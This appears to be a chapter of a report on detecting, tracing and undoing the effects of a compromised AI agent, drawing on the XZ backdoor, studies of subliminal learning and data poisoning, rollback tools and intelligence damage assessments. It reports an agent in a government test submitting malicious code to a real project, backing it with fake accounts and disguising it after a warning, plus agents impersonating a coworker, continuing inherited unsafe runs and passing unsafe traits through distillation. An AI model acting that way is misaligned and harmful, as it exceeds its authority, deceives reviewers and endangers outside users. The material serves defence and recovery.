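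Users had to choose an older version of XZ at once. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended 5.4.6, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, although Jia Tan had built and signed that release too. The Julia programming language community went further back, to 5.2.5, because Jia Tan's contributions began with 5.2.6. Version 5.2.5 had a known security flaw, so the community patched it, according to the forum notice *PSA*.

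CISA's choice turned out to be safe, but the agency could hardly have known that at the time. Lasse Collin, the project's long-time developer, records on its website (Tukaani, *xz backdoor*, 2024) that he published his first review notes on 15 April. He eventually checked the packages that Jia Tan had built for versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious.

Collin went through Jia Tan's commits one at a time. In his notes for Tukaani, he marks most of them "OK", often after small corrections. The exceptions include the backdoor commits, some of which look like routine updates to test files. Another commit sabotaged the check for a security sandbox by adding a full stop at the start of a line in a build file. Jia Tan once used Collin's remark about a technical detail as an excuse to update the hidden code.

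On 29 May 2024 Collin published the finished review and new releases. One release, 5.6.2, still contains much of Jia Tan's legitimate work, but *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* (Larabel, 2024) describes it as completely free of the backdoor. The developers left the malicious files in the project's history because the files do nothing without trigger code that was never in the public source, and rewriting the history to drop the eight commits involved would have disturbed the record.

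Collin's audit left out one directory, `.github`. Nobody had signed the commits, so he could say only that he saw no signs of fraud in the names attached to them. Even genuine names didn't reliably show who had done the work. By agreement, Jia Tan had filed one commit under Collin's name because Collin had done much of the work, and Collin had filed some under Jia Tan's name after editing them. An agent's owner will find the same mixed authorship wherever people have corrected the agent's drafts.

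### Checksums, signatures and rebuilding

Reviewers can check code by comparison as well as by reading it. Each comparison can prove something definite, but less than people tend to assume.

| Check | What a match proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) | The file is the same as when someone recorded the checksum | Whether it was already bad then |
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key signed exactly this file | Whether that person or agent was hostile, or had lost the key |
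| Comparison of a package with its source | The package contains the published source and nothing else | Hostile code in the source |
| Independent rebuild | The finished program follows from that source | Hostile code in the source, or in tools that both builders used |

The signatures on XZ's backdoored packages were genuine, because Jia Tan had the right to sign them. Comparing the packages with the public source would have been more useful than checking the signatures. The Openwall warning points to a line of the backdoor that was in the packages but not in the source.

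Such comparisons also turn up harmless differences, which someone then has to explain. Collin found that translation files in the packages differed from those in the source, because the packaging process updates them. He repeated the update and found that only a creation date differed. When he compiled the translations, he got files identical to Jia Tan's. He couldn't reproduce the PDF manuals exactly, because they contain a timestamp and depend on the version of the tools that made them. He reports that they look normal and have normal sizes, which is weaker evidence than an exact match.

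For the office agent, a checksum from Sunday can prove that the customer list is unchanged, but a checksum from Thursday or a signature made with a key the agent could use can't. Someone can recalculate the sales analysis from the original figures, although a letter can't be rebuilt from source code. The recalculation must not use the agent's scripts or notes, or it may repeat the agent's error.

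### A malicious submission to a stranger's project

An agent's work may also reach people who have never heard of its owner. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a simulated network to break into. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to myNetwork, a real open-source program, and used fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. The agent was pursuing its assigned task by means nobody had authorised, and no outsider had turned it.

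A computer science student, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the submission while looking for projects to work on. He posted a warning, and two accounts replied that the code was harmless. He told Reuters (2026) that their arguments made him doubt himself. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then confirmed his suspicion by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The project's maintainer rejected the submission for security reasons.

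AISI found out separately. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, which disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

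AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users it had contacted. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts. This part of the clean-up was also urgent because one agent had left accounts, files and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Leftover material on OpenAI's package server caused the relapse of 19 July in much the same way.

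After Demir's warning, the agent edited the submission to look harmless, so anyone who read only the latest version would have missed the problem. The approving comments were worthless as independent reviews because they came from the agent. Reviewers need to see every version of an item and to have approvals from people whose identity they can confirm. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

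### Why "no evidence of tampering" is weaker than proof

AISI also searched old transcripts for incidents it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 by the time of iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic did a larger search after four other incidents in which a configuration error let its models reach the internet during tests. It first searched transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

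Finding the four known cases is a useful test of the scan, but four are too few to measure how often it misses incidents. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test also covers only incidents Anthropic already knew about, and an incident that left no recognisable address would never have reached the second stage.

The same limit applies to an agent's files. Let $p$ be the chance that someone tampered with a file, and $d$ the chance that a check would reveal it. If the check finds nothing, and never raises false alarms, the remaining chance is

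$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and a check that catches 80% of tampering finds nothing, the chance of tampering falls to about 2%, but if the check catches only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Either result could be reported as "we found no evidence of tampering", so anyone who relies on that statement should ask what the check could have found. A match with a trustworthy checksum from before the compromise reduces the chance almost to zero, because practically any change to the file would alter the checksum.

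### When the agent's work becomes training data

Companies often train one model on records of another model's work, a method called distillation. Even correct, harmless-looking records may be unsafe for this use because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in which Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. A control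 group of students learned from lists written by an ordinary copy of the model.

The effect was sometimes very large. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely tell the two kinds of number list apart, so it would have been little use as a filter. But the effect varied widely. Lists of chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers, a few animals became less popular after training, and the model Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

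Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The researchers found that the effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. When they used Qwen's standard system prompt in both training and testing, the rate at which a student named wolves reached 50%, but it stayed near 13% when they tested the same student without a system prompt.

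This makes subliminal learning a less reliable way to pass on a trait, but an owner who uses LoRA and keeps the same prompt, as many would, is still at risk. The claim about full training may be too strong. In a later experiment on another model, Gemma 3, full training did transmit a trait, although the trait faded in most runs as training continued.

Records of an agent's work can pass unsafe behaviour to models trained on them, even after filtering. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer deletion and had it do 400 harmless tasks, such as listing files. They discarded every record that contained any of 25 kinds of deletion-related word or named a destructive tool, then trained student models on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, students of the main model chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of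 trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. When the tools really worked, 33.9% of the students' runs irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

The three groups of students in the main test ranged from 9% to 60%. The filter kept only 64 to 245 of the 400 records, but it kept nearly all the records from the control teachers. Dang and colleagues warn that the filter can leave a pattern across the data that someone checking one record at a time would miss. Neither their word filter nor a model that audited the records prevented the transfer.

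These results matter for turned agents because in many of the experiments the teacher had normal weights and got the trait from a sentence in its prompt. A false rule that an agent retrieves from memory enters its context in much the same way. None of the experiments used a planted memory, so it is unknown whether the invoice rule would pass to a student. The risk is probably greatest when an owner uses an agent's records to train a new version of the same model.

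### Clean data can strengthen the poison

If an owner can't identify the bad records, diluting them with good ones can go wrong, and so can training a small test model on the suspect records to see whether anything happens. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show how in *Homeopathic Learning*.

Researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Adding the clean data had created a backdoor triggered by the name. Training for just as many steps on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce the backdoor.

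Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the suspect lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German, and it is easier to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the trait when the name appears is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

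where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%.

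The same pattern appeared when a model was trained on examples of cheating on tasks under a prompt that asked for it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When the examples made up only a fifth of the training set, and the rest were clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7%. This second model gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time under the normal prompt, so a test without the cheating prompt would have missed the problem.

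For the effect to occur, the suspect examples need a feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine set-ups they tried. There also have to be enough poisoned examples, about 500 in one test with 100,000 clean ones. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German. In earlier work that they cite, where the poisoned examples were effective on their own, clean data weakened subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues ran their language experiments on two small models, using poison they had made themselves.

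A turned agent's records could easily meet these conditions. The records from Monday to Thursday might all mention the same supplier or carry the same agent's identification tag, while the clean records of similar tasks do not. Training on the mixture could then link the hostile behaviour to that name or tag. Removing such marks before mixing the data might help, but Clarke and colleagues leave testing this defence to future work.

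### Filtering or discarding

Filtering makes sense for invoices and code because a reviewer can check each item against a reference such as an order or a specification. A training record, however, can be completely accurate and still pass on a trait to a model trained on it. Rewriting the record may not help. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model with a strong preference for a certain animal faithfully paraphrased unrelated text. Models trained on the paraphrases increased their preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), poisoned data survived 11 data-level defences and affected models from other families, so the researchers recommend auditing the trained model as well.

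It may be possible to find a hidden trait in the trained weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train separate copies of a model on several kinds of work by the same teacher. Each copy's weights change by an amount $\Delta_j$. Skills vary with the kind of work, but a trait that the teacher passes on everywhere should appear in every change to about the same degree. Their estimate of the trait's direction is therefore

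$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes differ from one another. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ plays down whatever varies between tasks. Strengthening the result makes the model bring up the trait in unrelated answers, so that people can recognise it, and removing it from the weights suppresses the trait.

Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in one model, which lost almost no skill. The method gives a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It could also miss a trait that appears only in work for one customer, as a false rule about invoices might.

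An owner should therefore exclude from training everything the agent produced since the earliest date it could have been turned. If the data is needed, the owner should have a clean agent redo the tasks. The owner can keep the old records in quarantine as evidence. If the records are irreplaceable, the owner should train a model on the full mixture, including those records, and test it with prompts that contain the names, tags and system prompts found in them. If a model has already been trained on the suspect records, the safest course is to restore a checkpoint from before that training.

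## Can effects outside the agent be traced and undone?

By the time anyone notices a turned agent, it has usually acted on systems that its owner doesn't control. It may have paid bills, sent messages, changed permissions or passed a false record to other agents. Restoring the agent, cleaning its memory and discarding its files don't undo these actions. The owner has to find each effect, reverse or offset it where possible, and warn the people affected.

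### Following a bad input forward

Investigators date a compromise by working backwards from a bad action. To find the damage, they work forwards from the suspect input, following every tool call, message, credential use and stored record that depended on it. This takes a provenance graph. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, define one with two sorts of node: things, such as documents, tool outputs and memory entries, and steps, such as a search or a tool call. Its edges record how one node led to another. If $s$ is the suspect input, forward tracing returns

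$$D(s) = \{v : s \leadsto v\}$$

where $s \leadsto v$ means that a path of edges runs from $s$ to $v$.

Suppose the attacker had also planted a new bank account number in the supplier's PDF. The office agent copied the number into a supplier list that the company's agents share. The bookkeeping agent read the list and paid $8,000 into the account. A third agent, which arranges deliveries, took the supplier's phone number from the same list and emailed it to a haulier.

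```
Supplier's PDF
   |
   v
Office agent's session (Mon)
   |
   v
Shared supplier list
   |
   +--> Bookkeeping agent's session (Wed) --> Payment of $8,000
   |
   +--> Delivery agent's session (Thu) -----> Email to the haulier
```

Starting from the PDF, the search marks the six items below it. Four carry the false number or follow from it. The other two, the delivery agent's session and email, were marked only because they were near affected items. They are harmless because the phone number was in the list long before the PDF arrived.

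The search has also missed an entry in the bank's list of saved payees that will misdirect next month's payment. The owner typed in the new account number after reading the office agent's summary of the PDF, and no log connects the summary with the bank. Missing this entry does more harm than flagging a harmless email, which takes a minute to check.

More detailed logs reduce the first error. If the log shows which row and field of the list each agent used, investigators can rule out the delivery agent. To reduce the second, they can search every system for the account number, even where the graph shows no connection. This works for a number or an address, but not for an idea that someone has reworded. Investigators should also ask people what they did after reading the agent's messages. If the owner approved the $8,000 payment because of the same summary, the approval wasn't an independent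 check, though it looks like one in the log.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. For example, a false memory can cause an agent to make a payment without being evidence that the payment was right. A tool that only links an agent's claims to their sources doesn't record what influenced its actions, so it can't reconstruct how the agent came to act.

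### What the logs have to contain

Records of what entered and left each step help investigators trace the effects of a compromise as well as date it. For each tool call, they should include the agent, session, arguments, credential and response. They should also include any reference number from the outside service, such as a transaction number, so that investigators can find the same event in that service's records. For each approval, they should show who gave it and exactly what that person approved.

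Changes to accounts and settings belong in the log too. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The account still had the wrong name when the run ended. Someone who checked only the agent's files and messages could easily miss the new name.

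A request in the log does not prove that anything changed. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, replayed 200 recorded episodes from AppWorld, a simulated world of shopping, mail, payment and other apps. In each episode, code written by an agent had crashed after it might already have changed something. Comparing copies of the databases from before and after the crash confirmed a change in 145 cases. In 51 others the copies showed no change, although in 49 of those the request had reached the server. The copies covered the file, mail and payment apps only partly, so the lack of a visible change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Investigators need both request logs and database copies, and for anything important they should check with the service itself.

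Wang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering, and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from input to effect.

### How wide the search has to go

A search that stops at the first agent the attacker reached will miss any others that agent converted. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, tested this on groups of agents that exchange answers over several rounds. Some were attackers from the start, and others picked up a false conclusion from them. When the defence dealt only with the original attackers, attacks through memory succeeded 11% more after three rounds than when it also dealt with the converted agents. For attacks through tools, the difference was 30%.

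The full defence replaces the attackers and edits the hostile content out of the converted agents' replies. In groups running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, it cut the success rate of tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%. Because a converted agent must have received the false conclusion from another agent, the defence checks the converted agent's neighbours next.

A turned agent may be able to reach agents it was not meant to work with. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents in parallel. In one of them, mini-SWE-agent, each agent ran in its own container, but the default settings put all the containers on one network. The researchers passed three freshly made markers from one container to another. The same attempt failed in Harbor, which gives each project its own network. Investigators therefore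 have to check which agents could reach each other, rather than rely on their task descriptions.

The same researchers measured how readily agents continue unsafe work they inherit. In 20 scenarios, they compared agents that started a normal task with agents that took over an unsafe run already in progress. Across four model set-ups, the agents took the prohibited action in 0 to 5% of normal tasks and 40 to 95% of inherited runs. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to take it when they inherited an unsafe run than when someone asked for it directly. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe runs and inserted them into the agents' context, so they did not observe an instruction spreading by itself from agent to agent.

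Even at the lower figure of 40%, the problem can spread between agents. If an affected agent hands its work to three others and each has a 40% chance of continuing it, 1.2 agents are converted on average and the number of affected agents grows. With two recipients, the average is 0.8 and the spread eventually stops. These numbers are only an illustration, because ordinary messages may be less persuasive than a half-finished run.

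An uncleaned agent or document can also undo a repair. If the owner cleans the bookkeeping agent but not the supplier list, the agent will read the false account number again before its next payment. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when new agents found what earlier ones had left in a server's cache. Zhou and colleagues measured attack success across the whole group, so their results show that attacks kept spreading, but not how often a cleaned agent was turned again. It is safer to pause every agent that could have read from a marked one, clean everything they share, and check each agent before restarting any of them.

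*Mind Viruses* (2026) offers a usable criterion for checking whether an agent is infected. In its experiment, agents lose their conversation between sessions and keep only their files. An agent counts as infected if its files reflect the planted idea and contain directions likely to make the agent spread that idea in its next session.

### What kind of effect is it?

Once investigators have listed the effects, they need to know which ones they can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes. The examples in the last column are from the office.

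| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up a phone number |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | An edit to a private file that has a backup |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | An unwanted order that the shop takes back for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | A changed access right |
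| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls it or makes up for it | A client's invoices in the attacker's inbox |

A change can be undone exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent doing the recovery already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a message that a stranger has already read, for example, does not fully undo sending it.

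The class depends on the details of the action, so the tool's name is a poor guide to it. If the bookkeeping agent pays an honest supplier twice, the supplier will probably return the extra payment. If it pays the attacker, the owner depends on the bank to recall the transfer, which may be impossible once the attacker has withdrawn the money.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to services. They put 333 in R0. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in R4. They drafted these labels with the help of AI, and the labels may be too optimistic. One of the two authors rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and 75 of those ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

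Even when an agent's change can be undone, undoing it can erase other people's later work. In a set of small file experiments, someone else edited a document after the agent had. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A method that compares the original, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

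The owner of the supplier list faces the same choice. Sunday's copy has the right account number but lacks the supplier that a colleague added on Tuesday. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as two decisions: which safe state to aim for and how to reach it.

### Compensation and sagas

Compensation has a long history in databases. A database can cancel a short transaction before anyone sees its results, but a job that takes hours can't keep everyone else waiting. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga. The designer splits the long job into steps $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ that each take effect at once, and writes a compensating step $C_i$ for each $T_i$. If the job fails after step $k$, the system has carried out, in order,

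$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

If the bookkeeping agent orders goods, pays for them and books a delivery, and the owner then wants to undo the purchase, the compensating steps cancel the delivery, reclaim the payment and cancel the order. Because these steps run in reverse, each one starts from the state that the matching original step left. The result is equivalent to the starting point but not identical, since the bank statement now shows a payment and a refund.

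*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that apply this to agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the job. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. POLAR itself works out the recovery sequence before an action is taken, so a person can inspect the sequence before approving the action.

After a compromise, it matters who wrote the compensating steps, because a "refund" planned by the turned agent might also go to the attacker. *Robust Agent Compensation* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code instead of a model to undo actions, following tool descriptions that specify which action undoes which. Agents using this method needed between a third and two-thirds of the time and tokens that planning-based recovery took, or less. The paper also warns that a model planning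 its own recovery may compensate for things that need no compensation.

In three of Trofimov and Novikov's episodes, an agent recovering from an error without guidance emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the agent began.

A saga also undoes everything back to the start, but an owner usually wants to reverse only the steps that depended on the hostile input. If the company needed the goods, the order and delivery should stand and only the payment needs correcting. The provenance graph identifies the steps to reverse, but someone has to check whether later, legitimate steps relied on them.

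### How restoring an agent can repeat the damage

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint erases its memory of what it has done since, but does not undo those actions' effects on the outside world. If the owner restores the bookkeeping agent to Sunday's checkpoint, the agent no longer knows about any invoice it paid during the week, including the legitimate ones, and may pay them again.

Services usually guard against repeated requests by ignoring any request whose reference number they have already received. Zheng and colleagues show why this fails with agents. In their example, an agent transfers $500 under a random reference number, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It then repeats the transfer under a new number, and the bank treats it as a second payment. In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and never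 in ten trials without a checkpoint. A dishonest payee who runs one of the services the agent calls could cause the crash deliberately.

Whether the agent acts or saves its progress first makes little difference. Wu and colleagues built 96 small jobs, such as payments and messages, and interrupted each one between the two steps. After recovery, 90 jobs went wrong when the agent had acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and 93 went wrong when it had saved first, typically because it treated an action as done when it wasn't.

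Agents also repeat actions when they retry after an ordinary error, with no checkpoint or attacker involved. Trofimov and Novikov could judge the outcome in 143 confirmed cases. In 30 of these, the agent did new harm after the crash, and none of that harm had been repaired by the end of the run. Adjusted for how they drew the sample, the rate was 24.6%. Twenty of the 30 agents duplicated something, four destroyed something, and six did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. One small model in one configuration accounted for more than half of the cases.

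Asking the agent to label its own actions did not help. In a pilot with 17 episodes, the model had to give every action an identifier so that software could recognise repeats, but it gave repeated actions new identifiers. Trofimov and Novikov then checked whether software could recognise repeats by their content instead. Matching by content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 episodes it would also have flagged actions that the task required, such as adding a product to the cart again after clearing it.

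Restoring an agent can also bring back a permission it has already used. Suppose an agent uses a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both of Zheng and colleagues' trials when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but it failed whenever the server kept its own list of used approvals.

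### ACRFence's remedy

Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or otherwise faulty tool effects in every one. None of the frameworks guarantees that an action happens exactly once. As a remedy, the researchers propose ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools.

1. During normal operation, it logs every irreversible tool call, with the tool, the arguments, the branch of the agent's history and some context from the operating system.
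2. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It disregards details that change from run to run, such as reference numbers and times, and compares those that express an intention, such as the amount and the recipient.
3. It answers a repeated call from the log, and blocks a changed one until someone opens a new branch.
4. If the call would use a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent so before the call goes out.

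The remedy remains untested. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes a related idea further by checking five frameworks against a precise specification of what resuming should mean, and it provides a fix for the software that saves the checkpoints.

The design would need changes to handle a turned agent. The log also contains the actions the agent took for the attacker, and step 3 could feed a hostile response back to a clean agent, so investigators should first remove everything derived from the suspect input. The warning in step 4 would not stop an agent that tries to misuse the credential, so the service has to refuse the credential.

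Until such a tool exists, the owner can do part of the job by hand. Before restarting the bookkeeping agent, the owner can give it a list of every payment since Sunday, taken from the bank's records because the agent's own records may be wrong.

### Cordon and Planarian

Researchers have built two systems that take opposite approaches. Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's actions until it has checked the whole task, while Planarian (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent act and records how to undo each action.

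| | Cordon | Planarian |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent works on a separate copy, which replaces the original only after the check | Saves files and running processes at points the user, the software or the agent chooses |
| Outside actions | Wait in an outbox until the task passes the check | Take effect at once, with a compensating action in a log |
| Actions it can't handle | Blocks them or records them as beyond recovery | Refuses them |
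| Undoing | Discards the copy and cancels what is still in the outbox | Runs the compensating actions in reverse, then restores the files and processes |
| Main limit | Can't take back an action it has released | The prototype can undo outside changes only in SQL databases |

Cordon's check uses a graph of how each result led to the next. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise it and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the graph links the message to the password. An unprotected agent caused harm in all 45 risky tasks, and Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm occurred. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, noticed 5 too late and missed 26. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so it would probably stop fewer attacks from someone who had studied its rules.

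With Cordon, tasks took 23% longer on average when people approved every risky action, including the wait for approval. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon undid local changes in about 4 milliseconds and left nothing behind, whereas the usual restore commands of Git, a version-control program, typically left 73 differences.

Cordon checks one task at a time, but the agent stored the false invoice rule in one task on Monday and used it in another on Thursday. Cordon could connect the two tasks only if the label marking the rule as untrusted survived in the agent's memory.

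Planarian has a lower overhead, adding 1 to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database tasks. To make a database change reversible, it saves the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it touched, all in a single transaction. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. In a supplier list that several people edit, restoring the old rows could overwrite someone else's correction.

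Planarian also has two features that suit an honest agent better than a turned one. It keeps the agent's context after a rollback so that the agent can learn from its failed attempt, but this also preserves any hostile text in the context. It also lets the agent start a rollback itself, so a turned agent could undo a correction. An owner using Planarian for recovery would have to clear the context separately and let only people start rollbacks.

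Where a delay is acceptable, holding actions back is better than undoing them later, because only holding them back can prevent a disclosure. A company could use both, with an outbox for messages and payments and an undo log for its own databases.

Tools for tracing and undoing an agent's outside effects seem to be rare. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of an agent's stored state, though their survey covers research, not agents in use. They also argue that an outside commitment, such as a half-completed purchase, should stay linked to the stored record that authorised it. Without that link, an owner who finds a false memory can't tell which purchases to cancel.

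### Replacing credentials

A password leak can't be undone, but unlike a leaked customer list, a leaked password can be made useless. The owner revokes it, so that services stop accepting it, and issues a new one. The owner should do this for every credential the turned agent could read, even if the log doesn't show that the agent used it, because copying a password may leave no trace.

An attacker can also use an administrator's password to create new accounts, or a signing key to create new passwords, so investigators have to follow these in the graph as well. They should replace the most powerful credentials first, because an attacker who still has an administrator's password may read the other credentials as the owner replaces them. OpenAI's relapse on 19 July came through a signing key that nobody had replaced.

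The owner should do this from a machine and an account the agent never had access to, and shouldn't give the agent new credentials until it is ready to return to work. Logging attempts to use the old credentials is also useful. Some will come from forgotten programs that need updating, but others may reveal an attacker or an affected agent that the search missed.

### Warning the people affected

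When a disclosure can't be reversed, warning the people affected is often the only remedy left. If the clients whose invoices went to the stranger are warned, they can be suspicious of any letter that quotes an invoice number and asks for payment to a new account.

The provenance graph gives a first list of people to warn. The graph will have gaps, so a notice should include what recipients need to search for themselves: the times, the accounts and addresses the agent used, the reference numbers of its messages and the data it could reach. If the recipient's own agents read those messages, the notice should state this plainly, because those agents may have stored the same false record and may now be passing it on.

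Notifying affected parties quickly matters more than giving them every detail, since the attacker may already be using what it took. The owner can send a short notice as soon as it knows that someone else is affected and add details later. OpenAI failed to send the Australian government such an early notice.

A warning about changed bank details looks much like fraud, especially if it comes from the address the turned agent was using. The owner should phone the people most at risk, using numbers from a record older than the compromise, and give everyone else a way to confirm that the notice is genuine.

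## How do intelligence services assess the damage after exposing a mole?

Long before AI agents existed, intelligence services had to trace the effects of each betrayal, replace what it had exposed and warn the people it had endangered. The US rules for this work are in *Damage Assessments*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments* dates the directive to 27 June 2014.

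The directive requires an assessment whenever a disclosure of classified intelligence, known or only suspected, may harm national security. If the disclosure affects a single agency, the head of that agency is in charge. Otherwise the agencies work together. The assessment has to cover ten items, which come down to these questions:

- What did the person disclose, how, and for how long?
- Which sources (people who secretly supply a service with information), methods and operations does the disclosure affect?
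- How much damage has it done, and how much more could follow, for instance if the adversary shares the material with another country?
- Which weaknesses made it possible, and what should change?

The affected agencies check the draft for errors. Once the assessment is final, their heads must carry out the measures it recommends and report that they have done so. The directive also allows a more limited inquiry, called an equity review. It lists what may have been lost, who produced it and which operations it concerns, without analysis or recommendations. The owner of a turned agent could draw up a similar list on the first day from the agent's permissions alone.

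A damage assessment is separate from a prosecution, which has to prove particular crimes. Assessors also have to plan for disclosures that nobody can prove. Under the directive, an assessment must not unduly interfere with a criminal case. Seventeen days after the FBI arrested the CIA officer Aldrich Ames in February 1994, the agency's director, R. James Woolsey, ordered an assessment in two phases because of the pending trial. He asked first for an inventory of the classified information that Ames may have had access to, which a later study of the damage would build on (Woolsey, 1994, *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey re Damage Assessment*).

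Damage assessment can also continue long after a mole is sentenced. Local 10's *Ex-intelligence officer in Miami says most consequential espionage case in US history* (2024) reported that federal agents would keep debriefing Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador who had spied for Cuba, for months while he served his prison term.

The directive's ten items are mostly about secrets that got out. None directly covers whether the adversary used the betrayal to feed false information to the service. In the Ames case, that question troubled the CIA's leadership most.

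### Nine years of access

From September 1983 Ames headed the CIA branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had betrayed them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), this gave him access to all CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. On 16 April 1985, worried about debts after a divorce, he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington for the senior officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In it he described two or three Soviets who had offered to spy for the CIA, and he asked for $50,000. He thought he was giving away nothing valuable, because the CIA already believed that the KGB controlled these people.

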